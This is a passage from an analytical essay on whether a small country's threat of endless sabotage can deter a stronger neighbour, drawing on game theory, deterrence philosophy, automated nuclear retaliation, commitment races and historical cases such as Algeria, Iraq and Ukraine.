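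Having no end date makes the threat more credible in one way. If everyone knew that the resistance would stop after its twentieth year, attacks in that year could not influence anything the neighbour did later, so purely calculating fighters would not make them. The same reasoning would then rule out attacks in the nineteenth year, and so on back to the first. This reasoning depends on a known last year, so it does not apply to a campaign without one.

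But both sides would usually gain by settling. On the figures above, sabotage costs the neighbour 6 a year and the small country 3. If the neighbour offered the port's people 2 a year in higher wages in return for quiet, it would be 4 a year better off and the port's people 5 (own arithmetic). The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied which threats remain credible when the players can settle instead. They called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players would swap for another situation in the same equilibrium. Grim trigger, which punishes a single breach for ever, fails this test when the punishment hurts both sides, because after the breach both would rather return to peace.

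A threat of punishment can be credible if the punisher profits from carrying it out. If the neighbour had to return the port and pay compensation for ten years, for example, the small country would have no wish to cut the punishment short. But a far stronger neighbour would pay only if it feared the further sabotage that would follow a refusal.

Settlements also require trust. Fighters who hand in their weapons cannot be sure that the neighbour will keep paying the higher wages, or that it won't arrest them. This is another commitment problem, and it can prolong a war that both sides want to end. A neighbour known for breaking its word may therefore have more reason to believe a threat of endless resistance.

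### Whether a rational defender can mean it

The small country might try to decide before the invasion and then stick to its decision. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a rational agent can do this. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff. But once attacked, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because this would kill millions of innocent people.

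Kavka concluded that forming an intention could be right even when carrying it out would be wrong. He also argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form such an intention, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they see conclusive reasons against. The agent might therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that would leave him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

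The same conflict can arise without the moral question. Kavka describes a small country that may deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. It benefits from having this disposition but not from acting on it. The small country with the port has fewer moral difficulties than Kavka's nation, because saboteurs who attack only soldiers and cranes may do nothing wrong. But it still has to explain why it would keep retaliating, and keep suffering for it, after the threat had failed.

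The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that an agent does best if it is disposed to retaliate, and that the disposition deters only if the agent would act on it. He concluded that acting on it is rational, even though retaliation does the agent no good when the time comes. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) sets out this reasoning and a reply by Mark Vorobej. Vorobej argues that the best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but the best one afterwards is to let the matter drop. An agent who always adopts the best disposition would therefore let it drop, and because it knows this beforehand, it can't form the intention to retaliate in the first place.

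Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, argued that intending to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so it can be right to form the intention even if it would be wrong to carry it out. That may be correct, but it gives the stronger neighbour little to fear, because a small country that is still rational after the invasion will do what is right on Lewis's account and stop retaliating.

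Gauthier later withdrew his defence of deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that a rational agent carries out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. A farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own meets this condition, because he is still better off after doing his share. But if he threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin unless the neighbour helps maintain it, and the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

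Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. Suppose the small country's threats have already stopped the neighbour from seizing two islands, each worth 40 to it. The policy has saved the small country 80, so it is still 20 ahead after losing 60 by carrying out the threat over the port (own arithmetic). It would not be ahead if retaliating led to its own destruction. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat. By his reasoning, a small country can more easily make a sincere threat of sabotage than of a nuclear strike, although the nuclear strike would frighten the neighbour far more.

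MacIntosh thought the whole debate had wrongly treated the agent's preferences as fixed. If wanting to retaliate would make a country safer, it is rational for the country to come to want it, and once it does, retaliating is rational too. But governments cannot change their people's wishes at will.

### Making retaliation less of a choice

Most practical remedies try to make retaliation depend less on a calm decision after the attack. Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government that nobody expects to choose disaster can still make disaster more likely, for example by moving its forces so close to the enemy's that a local clash might spread. The small country could give explosives to thousands of reservists, so that some of them might use them even if the government surrendered.

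A threat that might not be carried out works best when the harm would be enormous, because then even a small chance of it matters. Sabotage does less harm, so it has to look much more likely before it deters, and a government that can threaten only a chance of it will find it hard to convince its stronger neighbour. The risk also begins before any invasion, since a reservist with explosives may use them in peacetime.

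Revenge is a more dependable motive for many people. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger can benefit those who have them, because others avoid provoking people who are likely to retaliate even when retaliating leaves them worse off. In 2017, Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi applied a similar idea to nuclear deterrence. They argued that the desire for revenge is part of human psychology and helps to explain why states believe that a devastated enemy would strike back when it had nothing left to gain.

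If the small country's people value revenge for its own sake at more than 60, they prefer retaliation to submission at the last move of the tree, and the threat becomes subgame perfect. Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can have senseless and destructive revenge among its ends, a view Kroon discusses in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. Lewis was more sympathetic to revenge. He thought that people could hardly love their country without being at all disposed to treat its enemies as their own, and he would not reproach an Afghan patriot who wanted to avenge his countrymen. But he condemned massive nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union, because it would fall mostly on people who obeyed their government out of fear.

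Anger more reliably motivates a single act of retaliation than a campaign lasting decades. Suppose fighters value hitting back at 6 units a year at first, this value halves every ten years, and the burden of fighting stays at 3 units a year. They stop after ten years, when the value no longer exceeds the burden (own arithmetic). People's anger also depends on what the invader does. French torture renewed the resistance in Algeria, but a neighbour that took the port with few casualties and kept paying wages might provoke much less anger. Most people in occupied France went on working.

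The small country could also rely on scattered groups that no government can call off. A neighbour can pressure or bribe a cabinet, but it can't negotiate with people it hasn't identified. In Northern Ireland, members of the Irish Republican Army who rejected its 1997 ceasefire formed the Real IRA, which killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh in August 1998. Public anger was so great that the Real IRA declared its own ceasefire within weeks.

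Small groups may also be less willing than a government to retaliate, because each takes the full risk of its own attacks but gets only a small part of any benefit. Many may wait for others to act. Their independence also makes it harder to assure the adversary that it won't be attacked if it doesn't invade, because a government that cannot stop the groups after an invasion probably cannot stop them before one either.

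### Retaliation by machine

In principle, a machine could remove the choice of whether to retaliate. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that would destroy all human life if its computer detected a nuclear attack of a certain size. An enemy could not hope that anyone would call off the retaliation. Kahn did not recommend building one, because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

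The Soviet Union built something more limited, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the Soviet leadership. If not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer would still have had to decide whether to launch, and he might have just lost his family and his government.

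In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same two political scientists call Perimeter fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation after a first strike. The Soviet government kept it secret during the Cold War, so it cannot have done much to make Soviet threats more believable in Washington. But it may have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could trust that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

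The main argument against going further is that warnings are uncertain. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, suspected a fault because the system showed so few missiles and radars had not detected them. According to War on the Rocks, he reported a malfunction. A fully automatic system might have retaliated against an attack that had not happened. If such a system had a 1 percent chance of making this mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistake in twenty years would be 18 percent (own arithmetic).

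Automation also suits a single strike better than a long campaign, because a machine that fires a missile has to work only once. Machines meant to sabotage a port for decades would need power, spare parts and somewhere to hide, all in territory that the neighbour controls.

### What people say they would do

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin then threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that people would control the launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. An earlier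 version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), explains that the scenario used a threat of at least one weapon because people might not believe a threat of a massive attack.

The experiment ran three times. In the first two runs, each person read one version. In the third, members of parliament read both versions in random order. The results below show the effect of automation.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Belief that Russia might launch by accident |
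|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% without automation | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference; about 39% either way | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

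The second experiment dropped a sentence from the first saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This made the two versions more alike, which may be why the effect on support for defiance was no longer statistically significant.

The members of parliament were more willing to back down from an automated threat but no more convinced that Russia would carry it out, which is harder to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters.

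In the port example, an increase of 12 points would protect the port if the neighbour had put the chance of retaliation at 60 percent, but not if it had put it at 40 (own arithmetic). But the experiments concern a great power with thousands of nuclear weapons, in a scenario where everyone believes the system is switched on. A small country would first have to prove that its system was on, perhaps by showing the neighbour how it worked, which might also show the neighbour how to disable it. The participants also knew that their answers would have no consequences for them.

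### A race to commit

The neighbour can also make commitments. Before the small country has organised any resistance, the neighbour could announce that it will take the port and keep it whatever the cost, and then promise the land to its own settlers. If the small country believes this, it has no reason to prepare a campaign that can't change the outcome. Gauthier suggested that a policy of resisting threats might be the rational reply to someone who makes them, and that threats might not be rational among fully rational people.

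Each side therefore wants to commit first. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees this and can still swerve.

Suppose each side must decide today whether to commit itself, without knowing whether the other already has. If the neighbour waits, the small country will commit itself tomorrow and the neighbour will get nothing. If the neighbour commits now, it gains 80 if the small country has not yet committed and loses 40 if it has, so it should commit if it puts the chance that the small country was first below two-thirds. If the small country waits, the neighbour will commit tomorrow and the small country will lose 100. If the small country commits now, it loses nothing if it is first and 160 if it is too late,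 so it should commit if it puts the chance of being too late below 62.5 percent. If each side puts the chance that the other was first at 50 percent, both commit, and they get the invasion and endless sabotage that each had hoped to avoid (own arithmetic).

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing mainly about advanced AI, named this problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), which argued that agents who judge actions only by their consequences may want to commit themselves as soon as possible, and that disaster can follow when they do it too soon. There is no agreed solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, proposed a method, but its writer later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The more modest claim that remains is that the method could stop a slight conflict between two sides' commitments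 from becoming a disaster.

The far stronger side has some advantages in such a race. Ignoring a threat of sabotage will not destroy it, so its commitment is not apocalyptic in Gauthier's sense. It may also face many weaker countries. Losing 40 over one port may be worthwhile if four other countries then give up plans for resistance that would each have denied the neighbour a gain of 80. But its promise to stay can fail the same test as the small country's promise to fight. Once sabotage costs more each year than the port brings in, a new government would gain by leaving, even if the old one had firmly ruled that out, as France's had in Algeria.

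### Deterrence and extortion

A policy of ignoring threats makes most sense against extortion. Suppose the small country demands 10 a year and threatens to sabotage the neighbour's power lines if the neighbour doesn't pay. Sabotage would cost the small country money and bring reprisals, so it has a reason to make the threat only if the neighbour might give in. If it knows that the neighbour never pays, it will probably leave the power lines alone. The neighbour then has the same peace it would have had without the threat.

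To comply with a deterrent threat, the neighbour only has to leave the port alone. It hands nothing over and loses only the chance to take something that belongs to someone else. Refusing to listen is also less likely to spare it the harm, because people whose country has been invaded may fight out of anger or in the hope of getting it back, whether or not they expected the threat to work.

A purely forward-looking agent may not distinguish deterrence from extortion. The consequentialists in Kokotajlo's argument don't care whether someone's past malicious behaviour created the choices they face. If such an agent expects to gain by ignoring an extortionist, it will ignore a defender for the same reason whenever it thinks the defender would give up after losing. To refuse extortion but still respect deterrence on principle, it would have to care who was trying to take what from whom.

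The wording of a threat does not settle whether it is deterrence or compellence. In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, Putin tells NATO not to attack, which sounds like deterrence, but he is protecting land he has just seized. They note that one could also call it compellence, because he is trying to make NATO abandon its promise to defend Estonia. After taking the port, the neighbour could likewise threaten to destroy a town if the sabotage began.

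The small country therefore has a reason to threaten sabotage only in response to an invasion. If it also uses sabotage to demand money or fishing rights, the neighbour gains more from a policy of ignoring all its threats, including those over the port.

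## When the threat invites destruction rather than restraint

The small country warned that its people would keep up their attacks for as long as any of them could. A neighbour that believes this can avoid the attacks either by leaving the port alone or by leaving no one able to attack. The argument's fourth premise is that the neighbour would lose less by restraint than by destroying the small country's people.

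The threat depends on the will of a whole population, so the neighbour can't end it by finding a few stores of explosives, and a ruthless neighbour has a reason to imprison, expel or kill that population. Restraint is then the better choice only if it brings safety and staying safe is less of a burden over the years than one brutal war.

### Whether holding back brings safety

Most research on assurance concerns strong states that make demands of weaker ones. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe, because a state that expects to win a war can always demand more later. One of their examples is Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when the United States would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons, so he had little reason to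 comply. Muammar Gaddafi obtained assurances before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme, but in 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him.

The steps that make a threat more believable also make the target doubt that it will escape punishment by complying. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), strong states get their way by coercion only a third of the time.

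Cebul and his co-authors tested part of their theory in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Participants imagined China demanding in 2025 that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

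On a five-point scale, greater Chinese power raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.35 points and had no significant effect on belief in the threat. It also made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist. In this scenario, power still helped China overall because it made the threat more credible by a larger margin than it made the assurance less credible.

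If power makes a country's promises harder to believe, a small country that could never win an open war against its neighbour should be convincing when it promises to live in peace. But Cebul and colleagues leave open whether weakness is enough, and sabotage doesn't require winning a war. They also discuss the political scientist Max Abrahms, who argues that extreme violence makes terrorists' threats believable but also leads governments to infer extreme aims and doubt that the violence would stop if they gave in. A neighbour may draw the same conclusion about a population that spends peacetime preparing for endless sabotage.

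The small country doesn't have to seem harmless to promise that its neighbour will be safe if it complies. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* calls this kind of promise coercive assurance and distinguishes it from the general message "I mean you no harm". The survey suggests that a record of restraint can support the promise without weakening the threat. The small country could build that record by prosecuting anyone who attacks the neighbour in peacetime and by keeping explosives under a single command, though the neighbour may find one command easier to bribe than scattered groups.

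How much reassurance the small country must offer depends on why its neighbour might attack. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, presents a model in which threats are widely useful but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. The small country therefore needs to offer much more reassurance to a neighbour that fears sabotage whether or not it attacks than to one that only wants the port.

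### Threats that stop and threats that don't

Assurance matters again if the neighbour invades anyway. Suppose it now holds the port, which earns 3 a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, those earnings have a present value of 75. Guarding against sabotage costs 5 a year, or 125 in present value. A campaign to eliminate everyone who might resist would cost 100 and, on a generous assumption, would leave the port earning as much as before. The 20 the neighbour lost in the invasion no longer affects its choice because it cannot recover that loss. The table shows what each course is worth to it from then on (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

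| The neighbour's choice | If sabotage stops when it leaves | If sabotage never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the port | 0 | −125 |
| Stay and pay for guards | −50 | −50 |
| Eliminate the resistance and stay | −25 | −25 |

The neighbour does best to leave if the sabotage would then stop, but if it would continue, leaving is the worst choice and eliminating the resistance is the best. Even if the sabotage would in fact stop, the neighbour expects to do better by eliminating the resistance when it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the sabotage would continue (own arithmetic).

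An invader that can end the sabotage by handing back the port loses only the 20 from the fighting, while one that can't loses at least 45. Refusing ever to stop therefore adds at least 25 to the small country's deterrent, but it also gives an invader that attacks anyway a reason to destroy the country. That seems a bad choice unless the small country is almost certain that the threat will work.

A stopping condition works best when both sides can see whether the other has met it. "Until your troops are back across the old border" is much easier to check than "until you have paid for your crimes." The Houthis' 2025 ceasefire with the United States was easy to check because each side could see whether the other was still shooting at it. But no stopping condition protects people from an occupier that gains enough by staying. If the port were worth 110, elimination would leave the neighbour 10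 ahead, and it would prefer that to leaving (own arithmetic).

### The cost of staying armed in peacetime

Even a neighbour that has no interest in the port may want to be rid of a population that can always hurt it. Powell points out that many models of war include the losses from fighting but leave out the military spending needed to stay armed. A state that considers both may find that it can deter an attack for as long as it keeps up that spending, but that a war to remove the threat would leave it better off.

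President Dwight Eisenhower worried in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union year after year would drive the United States into war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment.

Powell's model gives a condition for this. Let *M* be the share of their combined resources that two states spend on arms, and let *L* be the share that a war would destroy for good. Let *A* be the advantage of attacking, measured as how much higher a state's chance of winning is when it arms for war and strikes than when its opponent does. If both states are very patient, at least one prefers war when

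*L* < *M* + (1 − *L*)*A*

Suppose the two states spend 8 percent of their resources on arms. If attacking brings no advantage, one of them prefers war if it would destroy less than 8 percent of those resources. If attacking improves the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, that threshold rises to about 16 percent (own arithmetic). Both could be better off if they disarmed and kept the peace, but neither can trust the other to do so, so Powell counts this as a commitment problem. Unlike the preventive wars he also describes, it can arise when neither state is growing stronger.

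In Powell's model, a war eliminates one of the states, and the winner never has to arm against it again. The small country's threat is meant to deny its neighbour that saving, because the sabotage would continue after the small country's army was defeated. To stop paying for guards, the neighbour would have to fight a far more destructive war than an ordinary one. That ought to deter most governments, but it gives the rest a reason to be as destructive as possible.

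The prospect of a long future can make a war to eliminate a rival more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that two sides that understand each other perfectly may still fight, because winning today can bring an advantage that grows over time. If they settle, they divide what is available now but give up the chance to remove their rival.

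For example, suppose two equal rivals share an income of 100 a year, and each spends 20 a year on arms. Armed peace leaves each with 30 a year. A war lasts one year, destroys half of that year's income and gives the rest to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 25 that year, or 5 after paying for arms. From then on the winner gets all 100 and needs no arms, while the loser gets nothing, so each side's expected income is 50 a year. Over two years, each side can expect 60 from peace and 55 from war. Over three, it can expect 90 from peace and 105 from war (own arithmetic). Patience supported peace in Aumann's game because the punisher would still be there in later years, but here it favors war because the war removes the punisher.

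McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a similar prediction in a laboratory and found that conflict became more likely as the future became more important. The result shows that people can respond to this incentive, but participants risked only their earnings, so it is weak evidence about whether governments would choose to destroy a population.

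In the port example, suppose the neighbour spends 5 a year in peacetime guarding against the small country, and a war of elimination would cost 100. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the guarding has a present value of 125, so the war would save money. At 10 percent, the present value is only 50, and the war would cost more than it saved. The neighbour breaks even at 5 percent (own arithmetic, with illustrative figures). A more patient government, which discounts future spending less, therefore has more reason to attack, even if it never wanted the port.

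Better assurance reduces this danger. If a record of restraint lets the neighbour cut its spending on guards to 3 a year, the total cost, discounted at 4 percent, falls to 75, and elimination no longer pays (own arithmetic). Rich states may also find the cost easier to bear than they expect. The United States kept arming against the Soviet Union for almost four decades after Eisenhower's letter without starting the war or becoming a dictatorship, although by then the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to make a war far more destructive.

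### What stronger sides have done

In 416 BC, Athens demanded that the small island of Melos submit to its empire. The Melians refused, hoping for help from Sparta. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children. In 149 BC, Carthage tried to comply with a much stronger Rome by handing over hostages and its weapons, but the Romans then ordered its people to abandon the city and move inland. The Carthaginians fought for three years before Rome destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery. Neither city had threatened indefinite retaliation, but Carthage shows how little a weaker side gains by disarming when the stronger one fears that it will recover.

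Modern governments have often killed civilians because they could not defeat guerrillas directly. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, and counted a mass killing when a side intentionally killed at least 50,000 civilians within five years. Mass killings were significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, they were much more likely when the population actively supported the guerrillas or the guerrillas seriously threatened the government.

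The small country promises to create those conditions. The more convincing its claim that the whole population will support the saboteurs, the more reason a ruthless neighbour has to attack the population. By the same logic, the danger also depends on how much harm the resistance does, because a neighbour that loses a few cranes a year has much less reason for mass killing than one that may lose the war.

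The form of resistance seems to matter too. In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018) used a much lower threshold of 1,000 civilian deaths and found mass killings in just under half of the popular uprisings that sought to overthrow a government or break away from it. Nonviolent uprisings tended to be safest when they received no foreign material aid and persuaded soldiers to defect. Dockworkers who work slowly may therefore run less risk than saboteurs. However, people may also take up arms because their government is already killing them, so their choice of method may not explain all of the difference.

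### Whether brutality works

If mass violence only created more resistance, a calculating neighbour would have little reason to use it. The best evidence that it has this effect comes from American bombing in South Vietnam. Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016) reproduces a summary of a study by the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin. Air Force planners saw only rounded versions of computer-generated security scores for Vietnamese hamlets, so hamlets just below a rounding threshold were much more likely to be bombed than almost identical hamlets just above it. Bombing led more people to take part in Viet Cong activities and increased attacks on troops and civilians.

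Evidence from Chechnya suggests that indiscriminate violence can reduce insurgent attacks rather than provoke them. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not shelled. Much of the fire was close to random, which makes the comparison more convincing. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Lyall also found no sign that deadlier shelling provoked more attacks.

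Both studies compare places where the stronger side used more or less violence during a continuing war, so neither measures what happens when it tries to destroy a whole population. The Chechen result is also modest. If shelling reduced the neighbour's yearly loss from sabotage from 6 to about 4.6 (own arithmetic), the neighbour would still have to pay for guards. The two results may differ because the Viet Cong had the backing of a state and supply routes through neighbouring countries, while the Chechens were few and lived in a small territory surrounded mostly by Russia.

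The evidence that extreme violence can end resistance is stronger. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines the Second Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain defeated guerrillas with indiscriminate violence against civilians. British troops burned farms and forced civilians into camps, where about 28,000 Boers and at least 14,000 black Africans died. The Boers had a small population and little access to supplies from abroad. Britain also offered peace terms that included money for rebuilding and the promise of eventual self-government, so it did not rely on violence alone.

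Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) discusses a study by Gary Uzonyi and Richard Hanania of all civil wars from 1946 to 2006. They found that mass killing during a war was followed by a longer peace, while mass killing afterwards made a return to war more likely. Governments may kill more in certain kinds of war, and although the study tried to account for this, it is hard to rule out completely as an explanation. The result suggests that a neighbour bent on eliminating a small country would try to do so before the fighting ended. The small country can't assume that massacres will always produce more fighters.

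### What makes elimination a bad choice

Moral limits are part of the reason most strong states have not tried to destroy everyone who might one day harm them. French torture in Algeria turned people in France against the war, and Truman hesitated to use a weapon that killed women and children. But formal rules are weak protection. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) examined interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than other states.

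Moral limits also depend on whom the stronger side thinks they protect. Paul MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* puts the deaths from colonial wars at 25 to 30 million, 95 percent of them civilians. Several of the governments that fought those wars were also helping to write the laws of war. A small country is safer if its neighbour's voters see its people as much like themselves than if they despise them.

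Outside powers may punish or reverse an attempt to eliminate the weaker side. In 1999 Serbian forces drove about 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. NATO was already bombing Serbia, and after 78 days of bombing the Serbian troops withdrew and most of the refugees returned. But nobody used force to stop Russia from shelling Chechnya, because Russia had nuclear weapons. Outside powers are therefore least likely to help when the stronger side is also far stronger than they are.

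The neighbour may also need the people it is thinking of destroying. The earlier calculation assumed that the port would earn 3 a year without its dockworkers. If it would earn only 1, the neighbour would lose 75 from elimination but only 50 from staying and paying for guards (own arithmetic). Germany kept French factories and railways working during its occupation because it wanted what they produced. A population has no such protection against an invader that wants only the land, or that has its own settlers to run the port.

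The strongest reason to hold back may be that elimination can fail. In the peacetime example, a war costing 100 would save the neighbour 125 if it worked. If failure leaves the yearly cost of guards unchanged, the war pays only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of success. If failure angers the survivors enough to double that cost, the chance must be at least 90 percent (own arithmetic). Survivors may also be harder to make peace with. *One for All*, Livia Schubiger's study of insurgent groups active between 1946 and 2008, found that groups were more likely to split when the state targeted the civilians they claimed to represent. After a split, there may be no single leader who can promise that the attacks will stop.

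Keeping people, money and weapons abroad would make the neighbour more likely to fail if it tried to destroy the small country's ability to retaliate. But it also gives the neighbour more to fear in peacetime, especially if the people abroad don't answer to the small country's government. It makes the small country safer only if the neighbour believes those people will do nothing unless it attacks, and will stop if it withdraws.

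## Whether the prospect of long resistance has held strong states back

A threat of endless sabotage can deter a government only if the government considers it before attacking, as the fifth premise requires. To test this, historians must find out what leaders expected when they decided. That is easier when the leaders went to war, because wars leave inquiries, memoirs and captured plans. If the neighbour never seizes the port, it may have feared the sabotage or never much wanted the port.

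### Why counting cases misleads

Suppose 100 small countries each threaten sabotage, and each has a strong neighbour that believes the threat and expects losses of 128 if it attacks. Eighty of the neighbours value the prize at 100, so they never start a quarrel. The other 20 value it at 150, so they attack. Someone who studied only the wars would conclude that such threats always fail, although they had prevented four attacks in five (own arithmetic).

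*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) explains how selection can reverse what researchers find. General deterrence prevents a challenge from arising, while immediate deterrence has to work after one has begun. A state that makes a challenge despite expecting firm resistance probably wants the prize badly. The most credible threats may therefore fail most often once a crisis has begun, even if credible threats prevent most crises from starting.

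Fearon used this to explain a dispute over how often threats to defend a third country work. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 crises and judged that the threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of these as real tests of deterrence and found at most two successes. They excluded many cases because the threats were not credible, which, by Fearon's argument, should raise the failure rate among the rest. Neither success rate applies directly to a small country that threatens to resist an attack on itself.

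Counting years of peace has the opposite fault, as the American nuclear monopoly showed. Leaders' prior statements and plans are better evidence, though leaders often had reasons to hide their doubts.

### Attackers who expect a quick win

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1985), in *Conventional Deterrence*, examined decisions for and against large wars without nuclear weapons, including those of Germany and the Allies in 1939 and 1940. He concluded that the attacker's strategy matters more than the number of troops on each side. Mearsheimer (2026), in *Origins of the War In Ukraine*, restates his theory that a state will probably attack if it thinks it can win quickly and decisively, but will not if it expects a slow war of attrition. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 because it expected a quick victory, and he argues that it would not have invaded if it had foreseen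 how the war would go.

An attacker can also seize a small piece of territory and then defend it, which Mearsheimer calls a limited aims strategy. It is the easiest strategy to carry out, but the victim usually fights on, so it tends to end in attrition too. States choose it when they feel they have to act and have no quick way to win. His examples are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973.

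This supports the small country less than it first appears to. Strong states seem to dread long wars, but the neighbour can destroy the small country's army in a few weeks, so it has a quick way to win. In *Conventional Deterrence* (2018), an interview about his book, Mearsheimer said that a state with a huge advantage in forces is especially hard to deter if it also wants to change the status quo, as Germany did when it attacked Poland in 1939. The small country is threatening resistance after the quick win, so its threat deters only if the neighbour thinks of the occupation as part of the war it is choosing.

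A government can believe such a threat and still attack if it thinks its opponent may collapse before retaliating. In the port example, a 90 percent chance of retaliation brought the neighbour's expected losses to 128, more than the port's value of 100. If the neighbour also sees a 50 percent chance that the small country will collapse before any retaliation can start, its expected losses fall to 20 + 54 = 74, and it attacks (own arithmetic).

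### Iraq in 2003

American forces took Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq. Planners had hoped to cut the force from about 150,000 to about 30,000 by the autumn, and Vice President Dick Cheney had said that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators. When General Eric Shinseki told Congress that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, replied that it was hard to imagine needing more troops after the war than to win it.

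In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which draws on all the American intelligence agencies, gave the administration two assessments of what might follow an invasion of Iraq. According to the NZ Herald, one possibility it raised was guerrilla warfare against the new Iraqi government and American forces, though it did not call this an insurgency. Senator Jay Rockefeller said in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report on "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007) that the agencies had given "plenty of warning." But intelligence officials quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate committee drafts report on CIA predictions* said that the CIA had mentioned guerrilla warfare only in general terms, among many other possibilities, and had never predicted the insurgency in detail.

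The Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges* reports that President George W. Bush said he had heard many warnings, only some of which came true, and had weighed the risks against the rewards. By that account, he considered the danger of long resistance and discounted it.

Hardly anyone in Iraq could make the threat convincingly. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz reportedly said before the war that Iraq's cities would serve as its swamps and jungles, but few people expected Iraqis to fight on for Saddam Hussein. Many of those who later did fight had been his enemies, or belonged to groups that did not exist before the invasion. Nearly 4,500 American service members died before the withdrawal of December 2011. A population may be capable of years of resistance, but this does not deter an invader if nobody can announce it in advance.

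### Ukraine in 2022

Most Western accounts hold that Russia expected to win within days. Quillette's *Deterrence After Ukraine* argues that President Vladimir Putin understood the West, since NATO never threatened to fight, but misjudged the Ukrainians and expected crowds to welcome his troops. In a study of the invasion written with a Ukrainian general, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, concluded that Russia had planned ten days for the attack and expected to annex the country by August.

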